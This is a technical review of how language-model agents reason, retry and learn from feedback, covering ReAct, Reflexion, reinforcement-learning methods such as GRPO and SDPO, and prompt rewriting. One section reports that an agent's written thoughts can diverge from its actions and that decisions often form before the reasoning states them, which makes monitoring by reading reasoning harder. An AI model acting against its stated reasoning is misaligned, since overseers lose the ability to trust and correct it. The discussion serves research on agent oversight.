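Thoughts mattered much more here than on the Wikipedia tasks. Even ReAct's worst ALFWorld run, at 48%, beat the best action-only run. In the knife game, the action-only agent picked up the knife and tried to wash it in the sink while standing at a countertop. When nothing happened, it moved between countertops and repeated the same failed commands. The imitation-learning agent for ALFWorld had trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories for each task type but did worse than a frozen model prompted with two examples.

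The size of ReAct's advantage depends on how one chooses the prompts. The paper also reports the action-only agent's best results by task type, which range from 41% to 88%. These are too high to come from a run that scored 45% overall, so they are presumably the best result for each type separately. They average 64% over the six types, against 75% for ReAct, so choosing the best prompt for each type would close more than half of the gap.

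In the restricted version, the model's thoughts could cover only its current goal and subgoal. It could not note that a subgoal was complete or reason about where an object was likely to be. Yao and colleagues modelled this version on Inner Monologue, an earlier robotics system. In the knife game, the model wrote that it needed "a clean knife", took a dirty one and put it on the countertop, then kept trying to put it down again. So the gain depended on what the thoughts contained, although *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed it to the similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks.

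None of these agents could do any damage, because they could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and their purchases were not real. Yao and colleagues chose these limits because a model with wider access might look up private information or take harmful actions.

### The claim that visible thoughts make agents easier to inspect and correct

Yao and colleagues argued that people can inspect a ReAct agent more easily than one that only acts or only reasons. A reader can separate what came from Wikipedia from what the model supplied, and can see the stated reason for each action. In one of their examples, the agent was asked which of two board games came out first, San Marco or About Time. It found a district of Venice and a 2013 film, and concluded that San Marco was older. The answer was correct, but a reader would need the trajectory to know that the agent had found neither game.

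The ReAct paper also claims that people can correct an agent by editing its thoughts. In one ALFWorld game, the agent failed after writing a false statement in a thought. A person deleted that statement, added some hints to a later thought, and let the agent continue, and it completed the task. These two edits saved the person from typing dozens of commands. Changing a few of an action-only agent's commands might not have affected the rest of its behaviour.

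This demonstration shows that edited thoughts can redirect a frozen model, but it covers only one game, and Yao and colleagues left systematic study to future work. They did not measure how often such edits succeed or test whether the same hints would have worked as an ordinary instruction. They also did not test whether reading the thoughts helps people diagnose failures more accurately.

Later experiments support the claim about editing. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave an agent files to move, some of which were locked. They then replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on the substituted reasoning even where its own history contradicted that reasoning.

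Inspecting an agent's thoughts may not reveal why it acts, even if the agent follows edited thoughts. In one of the successful WebShop examples, the agent was looking for a sixteen-pack of banana chips. It approved the pack of 6 in its thought, but then selected and bought the pack of 16. The purchase got full marks, but anyone relying on the thought would have expected the wrong order. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports more systematic evidence of this gap. When researchers held a model's thought fixed and sampled the next step 16 times, the tool calls differed in purpose as well as wording.

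A model can also decide on an action before its written reasoning states the decision. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted a model's reasoning at many points in a grid-world game and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and almost always before the text stated a choice. The earlier reasoning may still have produced that preference, but *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that decisions to call a tool were often detectable before any visible reasoning began. This makes it harder to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

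### Reasoning between tool calls in current agents

Hu and colleagues describe ReAct's loop as canonical for agents that use tools through prompting. Current models no longer need worked examples to follow it, because their developers train them to reason between calls. The Chinese AI company MiniMax (2026) fine-tuned its M2 models on successful trajectories and then applied reinforcement learning. The trajectories had the form (r_1, a_1, o_1, r_2, a_2, o_2, …), where r_t is reasoning, a_t is an action and o_t is an observation. This is ReAct's dense format, except that ReAct includes thoughts in an enlarged action set instead of writing them separately as r_t.

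Anthropic once offered a "think" tool that the model could call to reason during a task, similar to ReAct's treatment of thoughts as actions. It now recommends the model's built-in thinking in most cases. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a user who asks what the revenue is from 150 sales at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. With thinking between calls, Claude reasons about the calculator's result before querying the database, and about the database's result before answering. Without it, Claude reasons once at the start and then makes both calls.

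ReAct keeps every earlier thought in the context, but developers still disagree about whether to do so. MiniMax reports that keeping them improved results across agent benchmarks, especially in web research and software engineering, but gives no figures. The standard format of the Qwen3 models removes them. Mouseli and Moayedi found that removing them made little difference to Qwen3-8B in episodes of eight turns, as long as the model reasoned afresh before each action. In episodes of sixteen turns, keeping the full reasoning cut the share of attempted moves and deletions that violated a lock from 4.6% to 1.7%. But old thoughts can become outdated. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved a file that had since been locked in 31 of 75 cases if its earlier notes were kept, compared with 10 of 75 if they were not.

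The thoughts have also become harder to see. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers who use Claude never receive the raw reasoning. The newest models return no reasoning text by default, though developers can request a summary written by a different model. Developers must send the thinking back unchanged with each tool result, and Anthropic's servers ignore any text added to a hidden thought. Developers therefore cannot correct Claude the way Yao and colleagues corrected PaLM, by rewriting its thoughts, although researchers can still do this with open-weight models such as Qwen3.

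## Reflexion: retrying a task with written lessons

A ReAct agent that retries a failed task has no record of its first attempt, so it tends to repeat its mistakes. Reflexion adds a step between attempts, in which a language model reads the failed trajectory and writes a short lesson for the next attempt. Shinn and colleagues, including two of ReAct's inventors, published the method in 2023 and tested it on household games, factual questions and programming.

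### The algorithm

Reflexion has three components: an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes the lesson. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models, and one model with two different prompts can serve as both. For attempt number k, the loop runs as follows:

1. The actor reads the task and the lessons in memory, mem_k, and produces a trajectory τ_k. On the first attempt the memory is empty.
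2. The evaluator computes a score r_k = M_e(τ_k), which is often just "pass" or "fail".
3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson s_k = M_sr(τ_k, r_k, mem_k).
4. The scaffold adds s_k to the memory, resets the environment and starts attempt k + 1.

The loop stops when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The memory usually holds at most one to three lessons, because the models of the time could read only a limited amount of text at once. When it is full, each new lesson replaces the oldest.

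### The mug and the desk lamp

In one of the ALFWorld household games, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it went to desk 1, which had a mug and a lamp, and picked up the mug. It then wrote that it needed to find a lamp and tried to go to desk 1, where it was already standing, so nothing happened. It moved on to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one, and failed the task after trying twice to use it.

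The model then wrote, as a lesson, that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there first next time. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp, completing the task in three actions.

The lesson helped, but its diagnosis was poor. The agent had failed because it found both objects together and then walked away from the lamp, not because it searched in the wrong order. On the second attempt it still picked up the mug first, and it needed only the lamp's location from the lesson.

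The lesson also closely follows a worked example in the self-reflection prompt. That example uses a bowl and a desk lamp in a room with the same furniture, and the lamp is also on desk 1. Its sample lesson is nearly identical apart from the bowl. So the case shows that a lesson can change what an agent does, but it is weak evidence that the model can work out why it failed.

### Reinforcement without training

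Shinn and colleagues call the method verbal reinforcement. Reflexion uses the score to prompt a model to write lessons, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses it to adjust the model's weights. The paper describes the agent's policy as θ = {M_a, mem}, where M_a is the actor and mem is its memory. Only mem changes, so deleting the lessons would return the agent to its original behaviour.

The lessons are meant to solve the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, which is to work out which actions led to a result. If an agent takes 30 actions and fails, the failure alone doesn't show which action was to blame. Reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts to find out. Reflexion has a model identify the bad action and suggest a better one after a single attempt, but this works only if the model is right. Shinn and colleagues compare the lesson to a gradient, the quantity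 used in training to determine which way to adjust a model's weights. The analogy is loose because the lesson is a guess rather than the result of a calculation. They also acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

### Where the success signal came from

The evaluator determines when the agent writes a lesson and when it stops, so the results depend heavily on the information available to the evaluator. Reflexion used a different evaluator for each type of task.

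| Task | Success signal | Lessons kept |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The game reports completion; a hand-written rule or a language model decides when an attempt has gone wrong | 3 |
| HotpotQA | Exact match with the known answer | 3 |
| Programming | Unit tests that the model writes itself | 1 |

The hand-written rule for ALFWorld ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. This rule contains no information about the solution, and a developer could write a similar rule for many real tasks.

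The HotpotQA signal is harder to justify because it depends on having the correct answers, and a user who has those doesn't need the agent. The scaffold told the agent only whether its answer was wrong, but even that can be enough to lead it to the right one. One question asked whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty had been a member of more bands. The agent said Doherty, learned that this was wrong, and switched to Craig, although in its second attempt it credited both men with seven bands. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports that Huang and colleagues found that gains from self-correction often come from using the correct answer to decide when to stop.

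For programming tasks, the model wrote unit tests, which are short checks that a program returns the right output for a given input. The scaffold discarded tests with invalid syntax and kept up to six. It ran each draft against them, and the model wrote a lesson if any test failed. This method needs no answer key, but if the model misinterprets the problem, its tests may contain the same error.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same month as Reflexion, had a single model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, up to four times, with no outside signal. Unlike Reflexion, which starts the task again after each failure, Self-Refine keeps revising one piece of text. It improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, with large gains where quality was a matter of preference, such as making a conversational reply more engaging.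 On mathematics problems it added at most 0.2 points, because the model rarely noticed its errors. ChatGPT's feedback on these problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the gain rose above five points when an external source identified the wrong answers. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, often repeated its draft instead of improving it, even when the researchers supplied the feedback.

### Results on household tasks and questions

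With the hand-written rule, a ReAct agent using Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. A ReAct agent that retried without lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds. Shinn and colleagues report a difference of 22 percentage points, which implies that the agent without lessons completed about 75% of the tasks. In many of its remaining failures, it acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, an error that the lessons almost eliminated.

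Each retry took place in the same room with the objects back in their original places. An agent that had found the lamp once could therefore write down where it was, as in the mug case, and skip the search. This is a use of memory, but it does not show that the agent became better at household tasks in general, because a lesson about desk 1 would not help in a different house.

Shinn and colleagues randomly sampled 100 HotpotQA questions and let the agent retry each one until it had failed three times in a row. They tested one agent that received the relevant Wikipedia passages and only had to reason about them, and a ReAct agent that had to search for the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three OpenAI models.

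| Model | Passages supplied: first attempt | Passages supplied: with Reflexion | ReAct: first attempt | ReAct: with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 77 | 30 | 55 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 57 | 71 | 26 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 68 | 80 | 39 | 51 |

All six combinations improved, by 12 to 25 points. The comparison agents, which retried without lessons, never solved a question they had failed the first time. This is surprising because the researchers sampled with some randomness, so a few retries should have succeeded by chance.

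Shinn and colleagues tested whether the lesson itself helped, or only seeing the failed attempt, by running a version that put the previous trajectory in the context without a lesson. Their released code lets the agent start its retry with nothing, the last attempt, the lesson, or both. Giving the agent both raised accuracy by eight points over the last attempt alone. This is the paper's most direct evidence that written lessons help with question answering, though the gain is eight questions out of 100.

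One case shows why it is hard to credit the lesson with a success. The question asked what role an actor in the film *Grown-Ups* was best known for in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* The agent looked up the sitcom's star, Gorden Kaye, who was not in the film, and gave the wrong answer. The lesson recommended searching for Kaye again, but on the next attempt the agent instead looked up Sam Kelly, who was in the film, and got the answer right.

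Exact-match scoring also makes the gains from retrying harder to interpret. In the ReAct study, more than a quarter of the failures that Yao and colleagues labelled were correct answers whose wording didn't match the answer key. An agent that can retry until its wording matches will recover some of those points without learning anything about the question.

### Why a score over retries is not a score for one attempt

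The figure of 130 out of 134 counts a task as solved if any attempt solved it. This makes it a form of pass@k, while most benchmark scores are pass@1. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would score 66% over three attempts and 99% over 12 without any lessons. Real attempts are not independent, because the agent fails some tasks every time, and this is why the ReAct agent without lessons levelled off. But the calculation shows how much of a cumulative score can come from retrying alone. The fair comparison for Reflexion's 97% on ALFWorld is therefore with the ReAct agent that had the same number of retries. The 71% that Yao and colleagues reported for ReAct's best run is not comparable, because that agent had one attempt at each game and used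 a different model.

A cumulative score also leaves out any harm done by failed attempts. The scaffold returned every mug and lamp to its original place between attempts, but if an agent cancels the wrong flight, writing a lesson about the mistake won't restore the ticket.

The Python scores avoid the counting problem because the agent checks its drafts only against its own tests, then submits one program to be scored once on the benchmark's hidden tests. Shinn and colleagues could therefore report pass@1, which they could not have done if the agent had used the hidden tests to decide when to stop. The agent still uses more computation than a model that writes a single draft.

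### Results on programming

HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems, and MBPP is a larger set of mostly basic ones. For Rust, a language with a much stricter compiler, Shinn and colleagues used automatic translations of the MBPP problems and the 50 hardest HumanEval problems. They also assembled LeetcodeHard, a set of 40 difficult problems from a programming practice site. The last column of the table gives the rate of false passes, the share of programs that passed the model's own tests but were wrong.

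| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone (%) | GPT-4 with Reflexion (%) | False passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 1.4 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 16.3 |
| HumanEval, Rust (hardest 50) | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 16 |
| LeetcodeHard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 | – |

The HumanEval Python score was a record at the time and made the method famous. The LeetcodeHard score doubled, from three problems solved to six.

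Reflexion made GPT-4 perform worse on MBPP Python. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to false passes. When a wrong program passes all the tests the model wrote, the loop stops and the agent submits it. About one in six accepted programs on MBPP were wrong, compared with one in 70 on HumanEval.

False passes explain why Reflexion failed to help on MBPP in Python, but not fully why it scored below GPT-4 alone. Accepting a wrong first draft leaves the result no worse than it would have been without Reflexion. MBPP in Rust had about the same rate of false passes, and Reflexion still gained 4.5 points there. Unless the gap in Python is due to chance, the agent must also have replaced some correct programs with wrong ones, which can happen when faulty tests reject correct programs. Of the MBPP Python programs that failed the model's own tests, 59% were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval.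 An unreliable evaluator can therefore stop the loop too early or send the model back to fix code that works.

### Removing the tests or the reflection

On the 50 hard Rust problems, Shinn and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn.

| Version | Share solved | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.60 | 30 |
| Reflection without tests | 0.52 | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | 0.60 | 30 |
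| Both | 0.68 | 34 |

Without tests, the model could not detect when a program was already correct, so it kept revising and broke some working programs. Without reflection, it still received compiler errors and failed test results, but its revisions brought no overall gain. Shinn and colleagues conclude that the model needs both a signal that something is wrong and a written explanation of what to change.

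This is the right kind of experiment because it separates the effect of the lesson from the effect of the retry, but it covers only 50 problems. The full method solved four more problems than GPT-4 alone, and the version without tests solved four fewer. Differences this small could easily be chance. The result suggests that reflection without a reliable signal is risky, which fits the MBPP scores, but it does not settle how much the written lesson contributes.

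### Where Reflexion did not help

StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, scored 0.26 on HumanEval Python both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues infer that only stronger models can write useful corrections of their own work. Two models are not enough to show how strong a model must be, or whether StarChat-beta failed at writing lessons, following them or writing tests.

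Reflexion also failed on WebShop, the simulated store from the ReAct experiments. Over 100 shopping tasks, four rounds of attempts raised the success rate from 33% to 35% with Reflexion and from 33% to 34% without it. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment there because the agent was not writing helpful lessons. In the first version of the paper, they blamed the store's search engine, whose results often decided whether a purchase succeeded. In the final version, they attributed the failure to a lack of exploration. In ALFWorld, the observations show the agent which objects and places it can try next, but a WebShop agent has to think of a better search query by itself, even after noting that the last one was too vague.

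### Comparisons at equal cost

The HumanEval result left open whether GPT-4 would have done as well by using the extra computation to write fresh drafts. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should compare a repair loop with an equal number of independent samples rather than a single sample. In their experiments the model could run each draft against the full set of tests, so it had a better evaluator than Reflexion's. On APPS, a set of harder programming problems, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times that of independent sampling when it wrote ten drafts and repaired each once, and 0.97 times when it wrote two drafts and made ten repairs to each. Replacing GPT-4's explanations of its errors with those of human programmers raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%, so the quality of the explanations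 was a limiting factor.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made a similar comparison for Reflexion. They ran the released code five times on HumanEval with its default settings and the April 2024 version of GPT-4. Reflexion averaged 87.8%, while GPT-4 alone scored 89.6%. Calling GPT-4 again, up to five times, until a program passed the example tests in the problem description scored 92.0% and cost about a third less than Reflexion. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Reflexion scored 80.2%, the model alone 86.5% and simple retries 88.8%.

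This did not isolate the effect of the written lessons, because the example tests come with the problem and are more trustworthy than tests the model writes. Kapoor and colleagues also used all 164 problems, in a modified version of HumanEval that includes example tests for the three problems Shinn and colleagues had left out. But the original comparison was soon out of date, because within a year GPT-4 without any loop came within two points of the 91.0% that had made Reflexion famous. Mirzaei (2026) and *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) both found that small models did no better with written reflection than with repeated fresh attempts.

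## Training experiments that turn feedback into changes in the model

Reflexion left the model's weights unchanged, while Toolformer and the fine-tuned ReAct models learned by imitating selected text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training makes the better attempts more likely.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The agent makes G attempts at one task, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward r_i, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the mean reward of the group:

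A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Suppose an agent tries four times to rebook a flight in a simulated airline, and only the first attempt succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, so the first attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the first attempt and lowers the probability of those in the other three. Some versions also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which gives 1.73 and −0.58.

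If all four attempts fail, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage, so the rewards don't change the weights. One of the failures may have produced a helpful error message, but the algorithm uses only the rewards. If all four attempts succeed, every advantage is again 0. Groups without a success are common on hard tasks. An agent that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group about 66% of the time.

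GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the successful attempt included a pointless search, training makes that search more probable along with the correct booking. Pointless searches also occur in failed attempts, so these errors tend to cancel out over many groups. This is one reason the method needs so many attempts.

### Why training skips the tool's text

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. The prompt explained only how to mark reasoning, queries and answers, and the model could search several times before answering. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the answer key and 0 otherwise.

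A trajectory of this kind contains tokens from the model and tokens from the search engine. Jin and colleagues marked each token y_t with I(y_t) = 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from a search result. For one trajectory y in answer to a question x, training maximises

(1 / Σ_t I(y_t)) · Σ_t I(y_t) · min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the trajectory's advantage and ρ_t is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping limits the size of each update. If ε is 0.2, a token in a successful attempt earns no further credit once it has become 20% more probable. A separate penalty, which also skips the retrieved tokens, keeps the model close to its starting point.

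Without the mask, training on a successful attempt would also make the model more likely to generate the retrieved passages, which could lead it to invent search results instead of searching. Training on a failed attempt would make even accurate passages less likely. *R1-Searcher* (2025) used the same kind of mask on the grounds that the model is not meant to generate the documents. Jin and colleagues report that masking made training more stable.

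Search-R1's average score across seven question-answering datasets was higher than that of baselines with retrieval, by 41% in relative terms for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Some of the improvement may come from learning how the answer key is worded.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared trained agents with the original models on pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. The trained agents kept their lead as k grew, under GRPO and two other algorithms, on tasks that included a grid game and multi-turn programming. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already tries, but if it had only made rare successes common, the original models should have caught up when given many attempts. The result suggests that the agents had learned to solve tasks the original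 models could not solve within the same number of samples.

The improvement can also carry over to other kinds of work. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports training an open model on long office tasks with MCP tools. The model's scores rose on five outside evaluations, including two in software engineering, which the training did not include. The trained agent checked its work against evidence more carefully in both settings, but the study does not establish that this caused the gains.

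### How one open-weight model learned agent tasks

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the whole training process for a model that has 375 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The team first trained it to predict 15.1 trillion tokens of text, then trained it on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens while extending its context from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The second stage included agent trajectories, so the model had seen many tool calls before reinforcement learning began.

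The team then made five copies and trained each by reinforcement learning in one area: search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or following instructions and abstaining when appropriate. Each copy acted in an environment such as an isolated computer, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team combined the five copies' weights into one model in a few minutes, keeping most of each copy's gains. Tests revealed remaining weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar scaffold formats, which the team addressed by fine-tuning on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the final fine-tuning took 8.6 days.

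The resulting model ranked first or second on most agent and coding benchmarks against four other open-weight models from about the same time, though it was weaker on expert-level science. These rankings compare complete models, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. But the team released the training data, the code and checkpoints from every stage, so other researchers can measure it. After extensive training on long tasks, the team's smaller models became prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the team added a short training stage to correct this.

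DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, also trained separate specialists for its V4 models but combined them differently. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a single model wrote its own answers and learned to match the token probabilities the specialists gave at each step. This technique, on-policy distillation, provides feedback on every token instead of one number per attempt. It requires a teacher better than the student, which a developer working on its strongest model may not have.

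### A model as its own teacher

One source of better examples is the model's own corrected mistakes. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a second model to repair an agent's failed trajectories with feedback from the environment, then trained the agent on the repairs that succeeded. On unseen ALFWorld games, training on the agent's own successes raised a small Llama-2 model's success rate from 8.9% to 37.3%, and adding the repaired trajectories raised it by another 14.1 points. After training, the agent needed neither feedback nor the second model. But the method discards repairs that still fail, even when the error message was informative.

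Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to use the message itself. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), one model has two roles. As the student, it reads a question x and writes an answer y. As the teacher, the same model reads the question together with feedback f, such as an error message or a successful attempt from the same group. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's answer token by token, and the feedback changes the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

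L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad[ π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) ] )

where y_<t is the answer before token t. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) ) measures how far the student's distribution p is from the teacher's distribution q, and is zero when they agree. "Stopgrad" means that the update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

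The method amounts to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for each possible token ŷ at each position:

A_t(ŷ) = log( π_θ(ŷ | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(ŷ | x, y_<t) )

A token's advantage is positive if the feedback makes it more probable and negative if the feedback makes it less probable. In one example, the researchers asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the feedback lowered the probability of the plus sign from 0.90 to 0.30 and raised the probability of a closing bracket in that position from 0.05 to 0.60. The plus sign's advantage would be log(0.30 / 0.90) = −1.10, and the bracket's would be log(0.60 / 0.05) = 2.48. Most of the other tokens have advantages near zero because the feedback gives no reason to change them,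 whereas GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same penalty.

SDPO can therefore learn from a group in which every attempt failed, provided the environment returns more than a score. It adds little time, since scoring an existing answer is much faster than writing a new one.

### What SDPO improved

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on the 131 programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6, with feedback such as runtime errors and failed tests. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final score. The feedback during training came from a random half of the tests used for the final score. This does little to weaken the comparison between SDPO and GRPO, since it applied to both, but it matters more for the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% on the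 public leaderboard without such training.

SDPO differs from GRPO in that it uses text and gives each token its own advantage. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per answer. This version still beat GRPO but scored below full SDPO, so both differences helped. The researchers also varied the teacher's input. After 60 training steps, the student scored 39.9% when the teacher received only the environment's output, 42.6% when it received only a successful attempt, and 48.3% when it received both.

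The method's success depends on how well the model can use feedback. SDPO clearly outperformed GRPO with the larger Qwen3 models and slightly outperformed it with the smaller ones, but did worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher also needs to change slowly. When it changed as fast as the student, the score never exceeded 36.1% and training eventually broke down, whereas a teacher frozen at its starting weights reached 48.8%.

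The tool-use results were mixed. The model had to read a tool's description and a user's request, then write the correct call. The table shows the highest percentage of correct calls reached within one hour and within five hours of training.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO, 1 hour | SDPO, 1 hour | GRPO, 5 hours | SDPO, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
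| Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 39.3 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO was ahead of GRPO with both models after an hour. After five hours, it was only slightly better for Qwen3-8B and was worse for Olmo3-7B-Instruct. This may be partly because GRPO made four updates from each batch of attempts, while SDPO made one. When the researchers limited GRPO to one update per batch, it reached 65.7% and 60.6%, below SDPO in both cases.

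These runs provide little evidence about learning from a tool's error messages, because the environment returned only a score and the teacher had to rely on successful attempts from the same group. Each task also required only one correct call rather than a series of dependent calls.

Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO on individual problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, updating the weights with feedback after each failed attempt. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts to reach the same chance of finding a solution as either independent sampling or a Reflexion-like conversation that kept the earlier feedback in the context.

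### Feedback during training but not in use

A programming agent can run its code and read the errors at any time, but a user's criticism usually comes too late to improve the first answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do better on its first attempt, without a critique. During training, the model answered a question, received a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and answered again.

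Their first method, also a form of self-distillation, trains the model to give the improved second answer straight away. It trains on that newly written answer, whereas SDPO scores the original answer again. The advantage is the second answer's reward minus the mean reward of the first answers. If four first attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and all four second attempts earn 1, each second answer has an advantage of 0.75. Subtracting the mean reward of the second attempts instead would give zero, so the model would learn nothing from critiques that worked every time.

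The second method trains the model to predict the critique, in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives first-attempt accuracy in per cent. Feedback Descent uses critiques to improve text without changing the model's weights.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Feedback Descent | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
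| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 5.5 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 3.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 41.5 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

On these tasks, training with critiques under ordinary GRPO did not improve the model's first attempts compared with GRPO without critiques. The model could earn its reward by using the critique it received, without learning to solve the task unaided. Both new methods did much better than GRPO on the puzzles, but only two to four points better in mathematics.

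Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of that content may have been the larger model's knowledge, which was not available to GRPO in the single-attempt runs. SDPO avoids this problem because its teacher and student are the same model.

### Training agents to recover from tool failures

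The SDPO and text-feedback experiments mostly involved single answers. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied similar ideas to agents that make many calls to unreliable tools. They collected 24,510 real error messages, grouped them into eight types, and inserted such errors at random into 557 simulated environments. Nine models attempted tasks in these environments. An analysing model then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 short recovery rules, each linking a common mistake to a way to correct it.

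The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful recoveries. For some examples, they restored the environment to just before the agent's first mistake, added the relevant rule to the context and let the agent continue. If it succeeded, they removed the rule from the stored example so the model would learn to recover without reading it. In other examples, the agent restarted the task or received a correction from a simulated user.

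The researchers then used reinforcement learning on groups of attempts, some clean and some with injected errors. They masked tool results and user messages out of the training loss, as in Search-R1. They also had the model score its own actions with the recovery rules in its context, much as SDPO's teacher does, and trained it to make high-scoring actions more likely.

Qwen3-8B averaged 40.2% on five tool-use benchmarks before training, 44.7% with Reflexion, and 58.6% after Agent-Reflex training. On VitaBench, one of the five, Reflexion lowered the score from 11.4% to 6.8%, while Agent-Reflex raised it to 17.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of storing lessons in the model's weights, because Agent-Reflex also learned from a large set of tasks and from the attempts of stronger models.

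Removing parts of the method gives better evidence. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench with disturbances added, the full method scored 45.9%. The score fell to 41.3% without the examples of recovering from the agent's own mistakes, and to 43.7% without the scoring based on recovery rules. So the rules helped, but even without that scoring, the method kept most of its improvement over the untrained model, which scored 20.2%.

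### GEPA: rewriting the prompt instead

Written feedback can also improve a system lastingly without changing its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to rewrite the instructions in a system's prompts. Reflexion's lessons are for retrying a single task, whereas GEPA looks for instructions that help on new tasks of the same kind.

GEPA starts with a simple prompt and runs the system on a few training examples. A language model reads the trajectories, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as compiler errors, and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool. It then chooses the next prompt to improve from those in the pool that do best on at least one validation example, favouring those that do best on many. With this selection method, GEPA raised the average score on four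 tasks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always improved the prompt with the best average so far.

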